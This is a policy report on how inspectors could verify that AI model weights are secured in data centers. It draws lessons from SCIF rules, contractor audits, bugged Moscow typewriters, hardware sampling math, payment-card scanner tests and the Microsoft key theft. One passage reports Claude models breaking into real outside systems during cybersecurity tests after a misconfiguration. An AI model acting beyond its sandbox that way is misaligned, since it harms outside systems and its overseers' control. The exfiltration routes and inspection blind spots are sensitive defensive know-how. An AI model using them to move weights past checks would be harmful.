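Guard response times that suit a room full of paper may be too slow for one full of disks. At 1 gigabyte per second, a thief could copy 300 gigabytes to a drive in five minutes and 900 gigabytes in 15 minutes. If an accomplice had already compressed the weights to 125 gigabytes, copying them would take about two minutes. The thief would still have to get out past the guards.

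The measured response time also ends when the guards arrive, before anyone checks the room. The guards protect the SCIF until someone with the right clearance comes to look inside, which by default can take up to 60 minutes. An inspector should time both arrivals. These times don't show whether the guards could defeat an armed team. Testing that requires a mock attack.

Motion sensors are also less useful in a data center than in an office. A SCIF relies on them when it is empty, and staff switch them off when they come to work. A training facility runs day and night, and the SL5 draft calls for two people in a Red Zone at all times, so the sensors might rarely be on. Protection would then depend on the people in the room, whom an inspector can't check with the four-step walk test used for sensors.

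### After accreditation

If an accredited SCIF has no waivers, other intelligence agencies must accept its accreditation. The accrediting official records the room and any waivers in a central register. An international body might want a similar register, since waivers show where a facility departs from the standard. According to the builder Adamo Security's *What's different in ICS 705-02, released in early 2022*, accreditations must now include an expiry date where applicable.

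The security officer of the SCIF inspects it every year and sends the results to the accrediting official, who must also be told immediately of any change that affects security. The official or a deputy inspects the room at least every five years, and sooner if the threat, the building or the room's record makes it necessary. Inspectors with the right clearances must be admitted "without delay or hindrance", even outside working hours in urgent cases. They can bring government equipment for detecting leaks and bugs. If they find the conditions unsatisfactory, the official can suspend the accreditation and close the room until the problem is fixed.

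A five-year inspection interval is reasonable for a wall but far too long for a data center, which may have a new generation of chips before the inspectors return. The SCIF system can work with long gaps between inspections partly because a cleared security officer watches the room in the meantime and answers to the same government as the inspectors. A company's security chief would not answer to an international body in the same way.

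### Reviews of private contractors

AI companies have more in common with defense contractors than with intelligence agencies. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the US Department of Defense, oversees more than 12,500 contractor facilities cleared for classified work. About 40 percent keep no classified material on site, because their staff work with it elsewhere.

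DCSA has two kinds of specialist carry out the reviews, one for the overall security program and one for classified computer systems. They go through the company's internal processes with the company's staff, following the classified work from start to finish. They discuss how someone might attack the facility, look for gaps, and check whether the company has fixed earlier problems. DCSA's *Security Review & Rating Process* describes the review as collaborative, with an emphasis on solving problems. The review depends on the contractor's staff being available to explain their work, so it is closer to a scheduled audit than a surprise search.

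DCSA then rates the facility as superior, commendable, satisfactory, marginal or unsatisfactory. It considers compliance with the rules, support from management, staff awareness of security and participation in the wider security community. A facility is rated at least satisfactory if the review finds no critical or systemic vulnerability and no other serious security issue. According to DCSA, 99 percent of facilities are rated satisfactory or higher.

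The 99 percent pass rate may mean that nearly all contractors protect secrets well, but it also depends on what reviewers are able to notice. A scale on which 99 percent pass does little to identify the facilities that a leading state could break into. An international body that adopted such a scale would probably rate most AI companies satisfactory too.

The vulnerabilities DCSA has on record give some idea of what this kind of review is good at finding. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 1,032 open vulnerabilities as of September 2025 in *Industrial Security* (2026). More than half concerned written procedures, training or the reporting of events such as employees' foreign travel, while 11 percent concerned information system security. This pattern may only reflect which mistakes are most common, but it could also result from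 reviewers spending their time on processes and records. DCSA learned of serious incidents mainly from contractors themselves, who reported most of the 815 security violations it handled in fiscal 2025, typically after classified data had ended up on an unclassified system.

### How many facilities go unreviewed

Defense Department guidance generally calls for a review every 12 or 18 months, but DCSA reviews facilities far less often. In fiscal 2023 it reviewed 3,618 of the 9,611 facilities it was responsible for reviewing, leaving about 6,000 without a review. It completed 4,634 reviews in fiscal 2025, or one per facility every 2.7 years on average. In 2021, during the pandemic, it completed only 49 and monitored contractors remotely instead.

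The delays seem to matter. DCSA officials told GAO that they find 1.5 to 2.5 times more vulnerabilities for every year a review is late. This is a rough figure from an agency that was asking for more staff, and facilities reviewed late may differ in other ways from those reviewed on time. But DCSA tries to visit the riskiest sites first, so those reviewed late should if anything be safer than average, which makes the increase more worrying.

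Money is the main constraint. DCSA spent $163 million on industrial security in fiscal 2025 and had 479 people working on it. The spending comes to about $35,000 per review, although it also covered other work, including a new computer system. In 2023 the agency proposed adding more than 400 field staff to catch up, but its superiors had not acted on this by September 2025. They were considering less frequent reviews or handing some of the work to the armed services.

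DCSA is moving towards cheaper methods. In fiscal 2026 it plans 800 to 1,200 remote reviews of facilities that hold no classified material, up from 100 the year before. A pilot called Operation Torch would leave more of the review work to contractors' own staff. Remote reviews make sense for facilities without classified material, but they would be a poor substitute for on-site inspection at a training facility, where the inspector has to see the cables and test the doors.

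An international body would find coverage easier, because far fewer sites can host the largest training runs. With $163 million a year, it could station people permanently at dozens of them. It might have more trouble finding inspectors who understand both data centers and state espionage and whom every member government would admit.

### Cleared nationals and foreign inspectors

SCIF inspectors are citizens of the country that owns the secrets and are cleared to see them, whereas an international inspector may be a citizen of the country most interested in stealing the weights. The final rules in the specifications indicate how the US government treats even friendly foreigners. They cover officers from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, the closest intelligence partners of the United States, who must already hold the equivalent of a top-secret clearance.

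Foreign officers who represent their own governments may not enter without an escort if the SCIF contains information that the United States doesn't share with them. Those who work under American supervision can move more freely, but only along approved routes and while cleared Americans are present. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center suggests marking off-limits areas with colored tape on the floor. An inspector from a neutral country, let alone a rival, could expect less access than either group of officers.

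Uncleared visitors may still enter a SCIF under the specifications if cleared escorts watch them constantly and the occupants know to put classified material away. A foreign inspector could then examine the doors, trip an alarm and time the guards' response. The inspector could not search for bugs, because only US government teams may do that in a SCIF. The inspector would also want the alarm drawings, but the accrediting official restricts them because they would show an intruder where the sensors are.

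When an American official accrediting a room finds a weak wall, the government learns about its own weakness and repairs it, but if an international inspector finds one, several governments may learn about it before the repair. The operator of an internationally inspected facility therefore has a legitimate reason to hide what the inspector came to see, and the inspector can't easily tell this from hiding a violation.

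The difference in legal power is smaller. Contractors accept DCSA inspection because they would otherwise lose their clearance and, with it, their classified contracts. An international body could have similar leverage if companies needed a license from it to train a model. But a company's home government would have to agree to this, and could also overrule the inspectors on national security grounds.

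Inspecting a data center during construction avoids much of the difficulty. The building contains no weights yet, so an inspector from any country could look inside its walls, trace its cables and test its alarms without seeing a secret model. The inspection would still reveal the layout of the operator's defenses. The operator could change the alarm codes, sensor settings and guard schedules before the first accelerator arrived, but not the walls, so a foreign government that had seen inside them would know their weak points for as long as the building stood.

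## Typewriters bugged in Moscow and the inventory of AI hardware

Inspecting a building before its walls are closed reveals nothing about the equipment installed later. In 1984, in an operation called Project GUNMAN, the US National Security Agency (NSA) found Soviet bugs inside typewriters at the American embassy in Moscow, even though the building was guarded and American teams had searched it repeatedly. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), a history by a former NSA historian, reconstructs the operation from agency records and interviews with participants.

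### Eight years of missed bugs

The typewriters were IBM Selectrics, which print with a ball that turns to bring the right letter to the paper. Soviet technicians installed magnetic versions of six of the moving parts that control the ball, and hid sensors in a metal bar that ran the length of the machine. Each letter moved the magnets in its own pattern, which the sensors detected. The electronics stored up to eight characters and sent them by radio, in very short bursts, to a listening post nearby. Soviet intelligence could read a document as a secretary typed it, before anyone encrypted it.

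The first bugged machine went to Moscow in October 1976. NSA engineers estimated that a skilled technician could install a bug in half an hour, and the FBI thought this had most likely happened while Soviet customs held the typewriters.

American search teams missed the bugs for about eight years. Much of their equipment dated from the 1950s, and the bugs' radio bursts were too short for the older analyzers to register. Soviet operators could also switch the bugs off by remote control while a team was in the area. The bugs transmitted in the same band as Moscow's television stations and filtered out the harmonics that another type of American detector was built to pick up. A newer analyzer might have caught the signal, but only if the typewriter and the bug were both on while the analyzer was tuned to the right range.

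Looking inside the machines did not help either. In 1978, a technician who examined typewriters at the embassy assumed that any alteration would be in the power supply, so he X-rayed only the motor, the switch and the starting capacitor. The early bugs ran on batteries and left those parts unchanged. The same year, inspectors found an antenna in the embassy's chimney, but nobody could work out what it was for.

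### Shipping the equipment home

In August 1983, the NSA learned that a friendly government had found a bug in equipment at its own embassy. NSA analysts examined the bug and concluded that taking equipment apart and inspecting it would normally miss such devices unless the very best technicians did the work. They proposed shipping the electronic equipment from the U.S. embassy in Moscow to the United States and searching it there. President Reagan approved the plan in February 1984.

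The embassy had no central inventory, so the NSA did not know what it had to replace. Diagrams often did not match the equipment that suppliers had delivered. The agency sent its own telecommunications staff to find out what was there, because an open stocktaking could have alerted the Soviets. It could obtain only 50 of the 250 typewriters the embassy needed, so it replaced the typewriters in the most sensitive areas.

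NSA staff X-rayed and disassembled every replacement before it left, and recorded anything unusual so that they could check the item against the record when it came back for examination. They coated components with a material that would show tampering and sealed the equipment in plastic bags that the Soviet Union could not copy. The staples on the crates had microscopic markings.

About 25 people then searched the old equipment at NSA headquarters. They looked at each item, X-rayed it and compared the image with a known standard. Many of them expected to find the bug in the encryption equipment, which they searched first. On July 23, 1984, a technician working alone noticed an extra coil on a typewriter's power switch, X-rayed the whole machine and saw circuits inside the metal bar. His colleagues argued the next morning about whether the circuits were a bug, since some typewriters had built-in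 memory circuits. The technician said later that he had been lucky and could easily have missed it after so many X-rays.

Six of the 44 typewriters in the shipment contained bugs. After the NSA taught other agencies what to look for, searchers found seven more in Moscow and three at the consulate in Leningrad, for a total of 16. The FBI could not determine where the typewriters had been kept or who had used them, because the State Department routinely destroyed such records every two years. As a result, nobody could say which secrets the Soviets had read.

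### The new embassy building

Soviet intelligence was also bugging the new embassy that the United States had been building in Moscow since 1979. Soviet workers made its precast concrete parts off site with no American supervision, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on Security at the United States Missions in Moscow* (1987). US intelligence had seen signs of bugging by 1982, but American teams did not begin a serious search until after construction stopped in 1985.

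The searchers found listening devices in the concrete and steel reinforcing bars turned into transmitters. They also found loose diodes, wrenches and pipes that the workers had thrown in to confuse electronic scanners and metal detectors, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cleaning the Bug House* (2012) recounts. Hyde, the senior Republican on the House Intelligence Committee, said in his statement *Embassy Moscow* (1990) that an adversary might want searchers to find a few bugs and think they had found them all. By then, engineers feared that digging out more devices would weaken the structure.

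A separate inspection by the National Bureau of Standards found the building's materials "generally of good quality". The bureau was checking whether the building was safe to occupy, so its finding had no bearing on the bugs.

In December 1991, the head of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, handed the American ambassador the plans of the bugging system. The ambassador replied that people would suspect the KGB of leaving out a quarter of the bugs. The United States eventually demolished the upper floors, rebuilt them for secret work, and used the lower floors for public business. The embassy opened in 2000.

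### What a sweep can detect

A sweep of the premises can find devices that are transmitting at the time and objects that look out of place. It will probably miss a device hidden inside a part that looks solid, as the typewriter's metal bar did. The NSA's laboratory had X-ray machines, months to work and unbugged typewriters for comparison, and the Soviets could not control the bugs remotely there.

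An AI training facility is harder to sweep in one respect, because an implant there doesn't need a radio if it can send data over the network. But the facility has thousands of identical machines, so an inspector can compare them. This would expose a change to a few units, but not one made to every unit at the factory.

The embassy's staff were the victims of the bugging and helped with the search. An AI company would have the same reason to help if a foreign service had altered its hardware. But if the company itself were hiding something, inspectors could not rely on its lists or its technicians.

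### Checking the inventory

A hardware inventory starts with the operator's declared list, which should give every device's serial number and location. Inspectors need to find out whether every declared chip is present, whether the building contains anything undeclared, and whether anyone has altered the equipment. A check that settles one of these questions may not help with another.

| Check | Is every declared item here? | Is anything undeclared here? | Has anything been altered? |
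|---|---|---|---|
| Rack count | Roughly | Only if it is in plain view | No |
| Serial numbers | Yes, unless someone has swapped labels | Yes, in the racks that inspectors open | No |
| Cryptographic identity check | Yes, unless someone has copied the chip's key | No | Changes to signed software, but few physical ones |
| Seals | Yes, if the seal fixes the item in place | No | Yes, for changes after sealing |
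| Laboratory examination | No | No | Yes, for sampled items, if the laboratory recognises the change |

Confirming that the declared items are present is the easiest part. At 72 accelerators to a rack, 100,000 of them fill about 1,400 racks, which one person could count in 23 hours at a minute each. The inspectors then pick entries at random from the list and read the serial numbers on the hardware. They can also run a cryptographic identity check, a form of attestation in which they send the chip a random number to sign. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a registry of unique chip identities, backed by random audits and a record of who has held each chip. The registry is meant mainly to stop smuggling, and chip counts matter most for treaties that limit computing power. For weight security, a missing drive is more worrying than a missing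 chip because the drive may hold a checkpoint.

To look for undeclared items, inspectors choose racks at random, open them and check that everything inside is on the inventory. This works for places where equipment is supposed to be, but inspectors can't randomly sample hiding places that nobody has listed.

Serial numbers and signatures reveal little about physical alteration. The bugged Selectrics were genuine IBM machines, and their serial numbers were presumably correct. To detect alteration, inspectors have to compare a unit with a clean one, by eye, by X-ray or in a laboratory, and they can't do this for every unit in a large facility.

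### How many units to examine

Nuclear inspectors have a formula for the size of the sample. Suppose a facility has *N* units, of which *d* are altered, and inspectors examine *n* at random. Each altered unit has a chance of 1 − *n*/*N* of staying out of the sample, so the chance that all of them stay out is about (1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*. If the inspectors accept a chance *β* of missing them all, they need

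*n* ≈ *N*(1 − *β*^(1/*d*))

An International Atomic Energy Agency technical manual (IAEA 1982) gives the example of a plant with 12,000 containers that each hold 20 kilograms of uranium. A thief who wants 1,500 kilograms has to empty 75 of them. Inspectors who accept a 5 percent chance of missing the theft need to check only 470 containers. The formula for this sample size is an approximation, but Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing*, found that in nuclear inspection its result is at most three items larger than the exact one.

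For 100,000 units and the same 5 percent, the sample depends heavily on how many units someone has altered.

| Altered units | Units to examine |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 |
| 50 | 5,800 |
| 10 | 25,900 |
| 1 | 95,000 |

*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about data audits. If fifty items are bad, a 10 percent sample includes at least one of them more than 99 percent of the time, but if only one is bad, the sample includes it only 10 percent of the time. These figures hold only if the auditor counts any selected item that the owner fails to produce as a failure. A hardware inspector needs the same rule, or the operator could hide a server by reporting that it had just gone for repair.

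The formula suits nuclear material better than AI hardware. A bomb needs a certain amount of material, so a thief has to take a lot from a few containers or a little from many. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) explains that inspectors make quick, rough measurements of many containers to catch large removals, and sensitive measurements of a random sample to catch small ones. They aim for a 90 to 95 percent chance of detection for the most sensitive material. Someone stealing model weights, however, may need only one altered device, if it has a fast connection to the outside.

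Inspectors should therefore give priority to the devices at the Weight Enclave's boundary, such as the outbound limiter, the encryption devices and the network switches next to them. An altered limiter could let everything out, whereas an altered accelerator deep inside the enclave still has to send its data through the outbound limit. The boundary devices may number only a few hundred, so inspectors could examine all of them and a random sample of the rest. The NSA similarly used its 50 new typewriters to replace those in the most sensitive rooms.

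### When the examination misses the alteration

The formula holds only if the examiner recognises every altered unit they examine. If they recognise each one only with probability *κ*, the chance of missing every altered unit rises to about (1 − *κn*/*N*)^*d*. The table applies this to 50 altered units among 100,000.

| Chance of recognising an altered unit | Chance that 5,800 examinations miss all 50 | Examinations needed for a 5% chance |
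|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 5,800 |
| 50% | 23% | 11,600 |
| 10% | 75% | 58,200 |
| 5% | 86% | More than 100,000 |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they treat each examination as an independent chance of detection. If all the altered units have the same implant and the method can't detect it, a larger sample doesn't help. The technician who X-rayed the wrong parts in 1978 could have examined every typewriter in the embassy without finding a battery-powered bug. An inspection body should therefore test its examiners by giving them units that its own engineers have secretly altered. The results give a rough estimate of *κ*, though only for alterations those engineers can think of.

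Better methods take longer. A team of 25, about as many as searched the embassy equipment, would need three working weeks to X-ray 5,800 units at half an hour each. X-rays may also be too coarse to reveal a malicious circuit inside a chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposed security circuit that needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, on an Nvidia chip that has 80 billion. A malicious circuit of that size would use about one two-millionth of the chip's transistors, and inspectors would probably have to destroy the chip in a laboratory to find it.

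Nuclear inspectors also depend on laboratories to detect small discrepancies. Portable instruments measure nuclear material to within 1 to 10 percent, and laboratory analysis to within 0.1 to 1 percent, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. AI hardware is harder to send to a laboratory, because a drive from a training facility may contain the weights that the inspection is meant to protect. The operator would have to erase or remove the storage first, which might also destroy evidence of tampering. The inspectors should choose the units themselves and keep them in sight or under seal until they reach the laboratory, so that nobody can substitute untampered ones.

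Inspectors also need a procedure for false alarms, such as the memory circuits that NSA engineers argued about. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) describes a way to check satellites for nuclear warheads that allows one false alarm in 1,000 inspections, with a closer second inspection for doubtful cases. At that rate, 5,800 examinations would produce about six false alarms, which a laboratory could handle.

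### Tampering and leakage in AI hardware

The typewriter bugs combined two threats that specialists now worry about in AI data centers: hardware altered before delivery and signals that escape from the building. IAPS, drawing on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, considers both neglected. Attackers could tamper with cables, cooling and power systems as well as chips. IAPS regards Chinese-made components as especially risky but warns that others may be vulnerable too. Inspectors who inventory only accelerators would repeat the mistake of the NSA staff who expected the bug to be in the encryption equipment.

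IAPS judges that current AI hardware is probably poorly defended against attackers who measure its electromagnetic emissions or power use. Independent researchers find this hard to study because manufacturers keep their designs secret. An inspector can measure what a rack emits, but may have no reliable way to tell whether the signal contains anything useful to an attacker.

Each burst from the typewriter bugs carried eight characters of four bits, or 32 bits. A 256-bit encryption key would fit into eight bursts. A set of weights compressed to 125 gigabytes would need about 31 billion bursts, or roughly 1,000 years at one burst per second. A modern transmitter could be far faster. Shielding protects against hidden transmitters even if nobody finds them. The 100 decibels of shielding in the SL5 draft standard would cover the 30 to 90 megahertz range that the typewriter bugs used.

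### Seals, suppliers and chip identities

Once inspectors or a trusted supplier have examined a unit, sealed it and kept track of it, inspectors need to examine it again only if the seal or the record shows a problem. Suppose 98,000 of the 100,000 units have intact seals and complete records. To be 95 percent sure of including a single altered unit among the other 2,000, inspectors would need to examine 1,900 of those units, instead of 95,000 of the full 100,000. The NSA prepared its replacement equipment similarly, with X-ray records, coatings and seals from the start.

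The supply chain makes a registry more feasible for AI chips than for most goods. Belfield notes that only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in making advanced chips, so registration could begin at the factory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes enclosures that would destroy a chip if they detected tampering. It estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

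Ansari argues that such protections should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear seals do, because preventing tampering by a state is unrealistic. This seems the right standard for an inspector, who mainly needs to know which units to distrust. But Ansari finds that the hardware mechanisms most useful for treaties are the least mature. On-chip metering of computation, for example, would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to spread widely enough.

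Seals and identity checks make it harder to alter or swap hardware unnoticed, but both can fail. A seal does not reveal an implant added at the factory before the seal was applied. A thief who extracts a chip's secret key can make another device pass the identity check as that chip. Carelessness can also defeat a good seal. In 1984, an NSA chemist visited a US Navy ship and found that the man in charge of its encryption keys had taken them all out of their tamper-proof canister.

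Replacement parts are a continuing problem because hardware fails every day. If 5 percent of 100,000 units need replacing each year, about 14 new ones arrive every day. Each must be examined and sealed before it goes into a rack, and visiting inspectors can't do this. Resident staff would have to do it, or a stock of spares could be examined and sealed in advance at a trusted warehouse.

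## Checking network isolation: payment cards, defense contractors and a stolen Microsoft key

A genuine server with clean firmware can still leak the weights if someone plugs it into the wrong network. Under the SL5 draft, the only cables connecting the SL5 Network to anything outside the building should be encrypted links to other compliant sites. To check this, inspectors have to follow cables, read settings and try to get data out.

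### From the diagram to a test transfer

Inspectors start by choosing links on the operator's network diagram and finding the matching cables. They then choose cables in the racks and look for them on the diagram, which can reveal connections missing from it. Both checks rely on the cable labels unless inspectors trace each cable by hand or unplug it to see which link goes down. Operators will rarely allow unplugging during a training run, so that test usually has to wait for scheduled maintenance.

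Inspectors then count the links that leave the building. Fibers normally enter through one or two rooms, where inspectors can compare them with the diagram and with bills from telecom carriers, which the operator doesn't write. To check where a fiber goes, a technician can send a light pulse down it and time the reflection from the far end. Light travels through glass at about 204,000 kilometers per second, so a fiber to a sister site 80 kilometers away returns the pulse after about 0.8 milliseconds. A much shorter time means the fiber ends or breaks closer to the building. The test measures the fiber's length but doesn't identify who owns the equipment at the other end. The count would also miss a cable that enters the building elsewhere or a radio link.

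The settings of firewalls, switches and routers determine where data can go along these cables. Inspectors should read the settings from the devices themselves, because a printout or screenshot contains only what the operator chose to include. The settings show which traffic the rules allow that day, provided the firmware reports them accurately. The change log can show when rules were edited. If staff edited many rules in the week before the visit, inspectors should ask for the old versions.

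The management network needs a separate check. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends giving it the highest level of protection, because an intrusion there can spread across the whole cluster. A site with 100,000 accelerators, at eight to a server, has 12,500 baseboard management controllers. Inspectors can try to reach a sample of them from an ordinary machine and look for connections that equipment suppliers use for remote support. Failed attempts show only that the sampled controllers can't be reached from that machine, and inspectors have to assume that the others have the same settings.

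Finally, inspectors place a file of random numbers, as large as a checkpoint, inside the Weight Enclave and try to send it to a server they control. They can try ordinary web traffic, the management network, and the lookups that translate website names into addresses, which firewalls often let through. If they use the approved exit, the file should move no faster than the outbound limit allows. If it arrives by any other route, the isolation has failed. If it doesn't arrive, the inspectors know only that the routes they tried were closed that day. The operator should not learn the server's address in advance, because it could then block only that address and leave the rest of the internet open.

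Test transfers can also catch honest mistakes. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) reports that the models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environments to the internet. If an inspector had interviewed the people running these tests, they would presumably have said, sincerely, that the environments were isolated. Operators probably guard test environments less closely than their weights, but the same kind of mistake could happen in a Weight Enclave.

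### Traffic inside the cluster

An ordinary company protects its network mainly at the edge, where traffic passes through a firewall that can examine and block it. In a training cluster, most traffic flows between accelerators and never reaches the edge. The Foundation for American Innovation found that widely used security standards, including NIST's SP 800-53 and ISO/IEC 27001, rely on inspection points that do not exist in the networks that link accelerators.

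Adding inspection points would be difficult because the network is so fast. A link of 400 gigabits per second carries 50 gigabytes each second. If each of 100,000 accelerators has one, the cluster can move 5 petabytes per second, or 2,500 copies of a 2-terabyte model. The foundation warns that the methods used to monitor ordinary corporate networks may be infeasible at these rates.

Even a perfect recording of the traffic might not help much. Pieces of the weights constantly move between machines during training, so the traffic from a thief gathering a copy on one machine may look like that of a normal job. Inspectors therefore have to focus on the places where traffic narrows, such as the enclave's exit and the storage that holds checkpoints. They can ask which accounts and machines may read the checkpoints, then compare the answer with the storage system's log. Existing standards don't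 cover checkpoint access well enough, according to the foundation, so inspectors would need to write this test themselves.

Inspectors should also ask who may halt a training run if a theft seems to be under way. The foundation points out that lost computing time complicates this decision. An engineer who sees a suspicious transfer at night may hesitate to stop thousands of accelerators without permission, and a fast transfer could finish before the engineer finds a manager. Inspectors can test this with a drill in which staff go through every step except the shutdown.

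### Six scanners and a deliberately flawed shop

Auditors have long checked networks that handle payment cards. The card companies require every shop that accepts cards to meet a common security standard. Shops that handle fewer than about a million transactions a year generally don't need a visit from an auditor. They fill in a questionnaire and hire a company to scan their website remotely every quarter.

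In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020) tested how good these scans are. They built a working online shop with 35 security flaws, 29 of which a remote scanner should be able to detect, and ordered scans from six companies. Whenever a company refused to certify the shop, the researchers fixed only what it demanded and ordered another scan, until the shop passed. They kept the companies anonymous, partly because some scanning contracts forbid customers from publishing test results.

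| Scanner | Price | On the industry's approved list | Flaws detected (of 29) | Detected flaws it required the shop to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 21 |
| 1 and 4 (shared scanning system) | $2,995 and $495 a year | Yes | 17 | 10 |
| 5 | $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 13 |
| 6 | $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 9 |
| 3 | $67 a month | No | 7 | 3 |

All six companies certified the shop while it still had serious flaws. Seven flaws were missed by every scanner, including a login form that let an attacker send commands to the database and pages that sent login details without encryption. Each scanner had sent the shop between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests to look for such flaws. Four general website scanners then looked for the seven missed flaws and together found only two.

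More worryingly, four of the six companies certified the shop even though every scanner had detected that its database was reachable from the internet. This flaw is the closest thing in the study to a failure of isolation, and under the industry's guidelines, a shop with it should fail. Rahaman and colleagues suggest the companies were lenient because one that fails too many shops may lose customers to a more lenient competitor. An AI inspection body should therefore not let operators choose and pay their own inspectors.

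Rahaman and colleagues then checked 1,203 real shops for 17 of the flaws, leaving out any test that might disrupt a live website. Of these shops, 86 percent had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them from certification. The researchers assumed that most of the shops had passed a scan, because banks require one, but they couldn't confirm it. The most common flaw, which affected 63 percent of the shops, was a failure to check that scripts loaded from other websites were unaltered. Only 59 shops, or 5 percent, had left their database port open to the internet.

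An on-site inspector can see much more than a remote scanner. Six of the 35 planted flaws concerned stored data, such as card numbers in plain text, which no remote scan could reach. Questionnaires are a weak substitute for a visit. The longest one for shops has 340 questions, and a scanner could check the answers to only 31 of them. But visits don't guarantee security. The retailer Target was officially compliant in 2013, and a retailer of its size would normally have needed an on-site audit, yet it lost the details of 40 million cards that year through insecure practices in its internal networks.

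The council that runs the payment card standard makes scanning companies pass a test on a flawed network before it approves them, and it keeps changing the test so that they can't learn the answers. An AI inspection body could test its teams on a small replica of a training network that contains undocumented links. The test should also require teams to write a pass-or-fail verdict, since four of the six scanning companies found the open database and passed the shop anyway.

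### What defense contractors had promised

The Pentagon's 2019 audit of its contractors is closer to an AI inspection, because auditors went inside the companies' networks. Contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified military information must agree by contract to follow SP 800-171, NIST's security requirements for such information on private networks. The Pentagon's contracting offices had no process for checking whether contractors did so, before or after awarding a contract, so in effect they relied on the contractors' signed agreements.

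The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) examined the networks of nine contractors that had accepted this clause and found weaknesses at all nine.

| What SP 800-171 requires | Contractors that fell short, out of nine |
|---|---|
| A second proof of identity besides a password | 7 |
| Scanning the network for known flaws | 2 |
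| Fixing known flaws in good time | 6 |
| Protecting data on removable drives and discs | 6 |
| Limiting each user's access to what the job needs | 3 |
| Producing and reviewing records of system activity | 3 |
| Physical protection of systems and buildings | 2 |
| Controlling the network's outer boundary | 1 |

The table leaves out passwords and automatic screen locking because the auditors judged those partly by stricter military rules that did not bind the contractors. The nine companies are not a representative sample. The auditors picked 26 of 12,075 contractors without a statistical method, and most of the 26 held no relevant information on their own networks. The audit therefore can't show what share of all contractors break the rules, but it shows that a signed promise was poor evidence of compliance at these nine.

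Some of the contractors' explanations would probably come up in an AI inspection too. One company considered a second proof of identity unnecessary because its building was physically secure. Another let staff copy data to any drive without enforcing encryption, and its systems administrator said the data was not sensitive enough to require it. A third had hired an outside firm to guard the edge of its network but had no agreement that let it oversee the firm's work, so an inspector would have had to ask the outside firm about the firewall.

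By comparing scans from different dates, the auditors could see how quickly contractors dealt with flaws, which a single scan would not have shown. At one contractor, a scan in July 2018 found 638 flaws, and 432 of them were still there in September, including 37 rated critical. At least one serious flaw had been public knowledge since 2015. The contractor said that keeping a full list of unfixed flaws would take too much effort. AI inspectors could ask for several months of past scans and follow a few flaws from one scan to the next.

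Finding a weakness also doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it. In May 2017, the same watchdog found that one contractor's staff logged in with only a password. When auditors returned in November 2018, the company still hadn't finished adding a second proof of identity to its 200 workstations. Another company reported that classified information had reached its unclassified systems, including a commercial cloud service and a webmail server. The information stayed there unprotected for almost two years because neither the company nor the responsible agency acted promptly. The Pentagon knew about both problems and had the power to withhold contracts.

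The DoD Office of Inspector General's later *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* (2022) examined contractors that do military research. Inside Defense reported that these contractors were also failing to protect sensitive information on their networks.

### A signing key from 2016

In May and June 2023, hackers whom investigators link to the Chinese government broke into email accounts at 22 organisations, including those of the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). Microsoft uses such keys to sign the digital passes that let people into their accounts, so anyone who has a key can forge those passes.

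As with model weights, a thief can copy a signing key without the owner noticing. But the key is tiny, so a limit on outbound data would not have stopped it from leaving.

Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. It replaced such keys by hand, but stopped in 2021 after the procedure contributed to a large outage. It had no automatic alert for old keys, so this one still worked in 2023. The key should have opened only consumer accounts, but a separate software flaw let it open company and government accounts too.

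The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and industry experts, examined the rules behind security certificates like Microsoft's. US agencies buy cloud services through an approval program called FedRAMP, which draws many of its requirements from NIST's SP 800-53. The board found that the government's requirements did not consistently call for sound key management, so an assessor could have checked every required item without asking how old the keys were. The board did not list Microsoft's certificates, so its review does not show which assessors had looked at the signing system.

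This matters for AI facilities because the SL5 draft builds on SP 800-53 too. Inspectors who follow a catalog of requirements will miss what it omits, however careful they are. The board found the gap partly by asking Microsoft's competitors how they protected their own keys. Google, for example, had redesigned its system after hackers attacked it in 2009, and replaced keys automatically where it could. An international body that inspects several AI companies could make the same comparison before a theft happens. It would need the companies' permission to use what it learns at one site when it asks questions at another.

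A visit can also catch a problem like the old key, unlike a lapse of a few days. The key was overdue for retirement for more than two years, and an inspector could have found it on any day in that time by asking for the creation date of every active key. The inspector would have had to think of asking, though, and that question is much more obvious now than it was in 2022.

Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, but when the board finished its review nine months after the discovery, the company still did not know how or when the key had been stolen. It lacked the logs that might have shown this. In September 2023 it had published a probable explanation, which it corrected six months later after repeated questions from the board.

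Microsoft's leading hypothesis is that the key left its isolated signing network by mistake during routine maintenance. When a program fails, engineers may save a copy of the computer's memory, called a crash dump, to find the cause. Microsoft's procedures had allowed engineers to move crash dumps from the isolated network to an ordinary one, where hackers had taken over an engineer's account in 2021. Microsoft has found no crash dump that contained the key, so its hypothesis remains a guess. A crash dump from a training machine could contain part of the weights, so inspectors should ask where these files go and who can open them.

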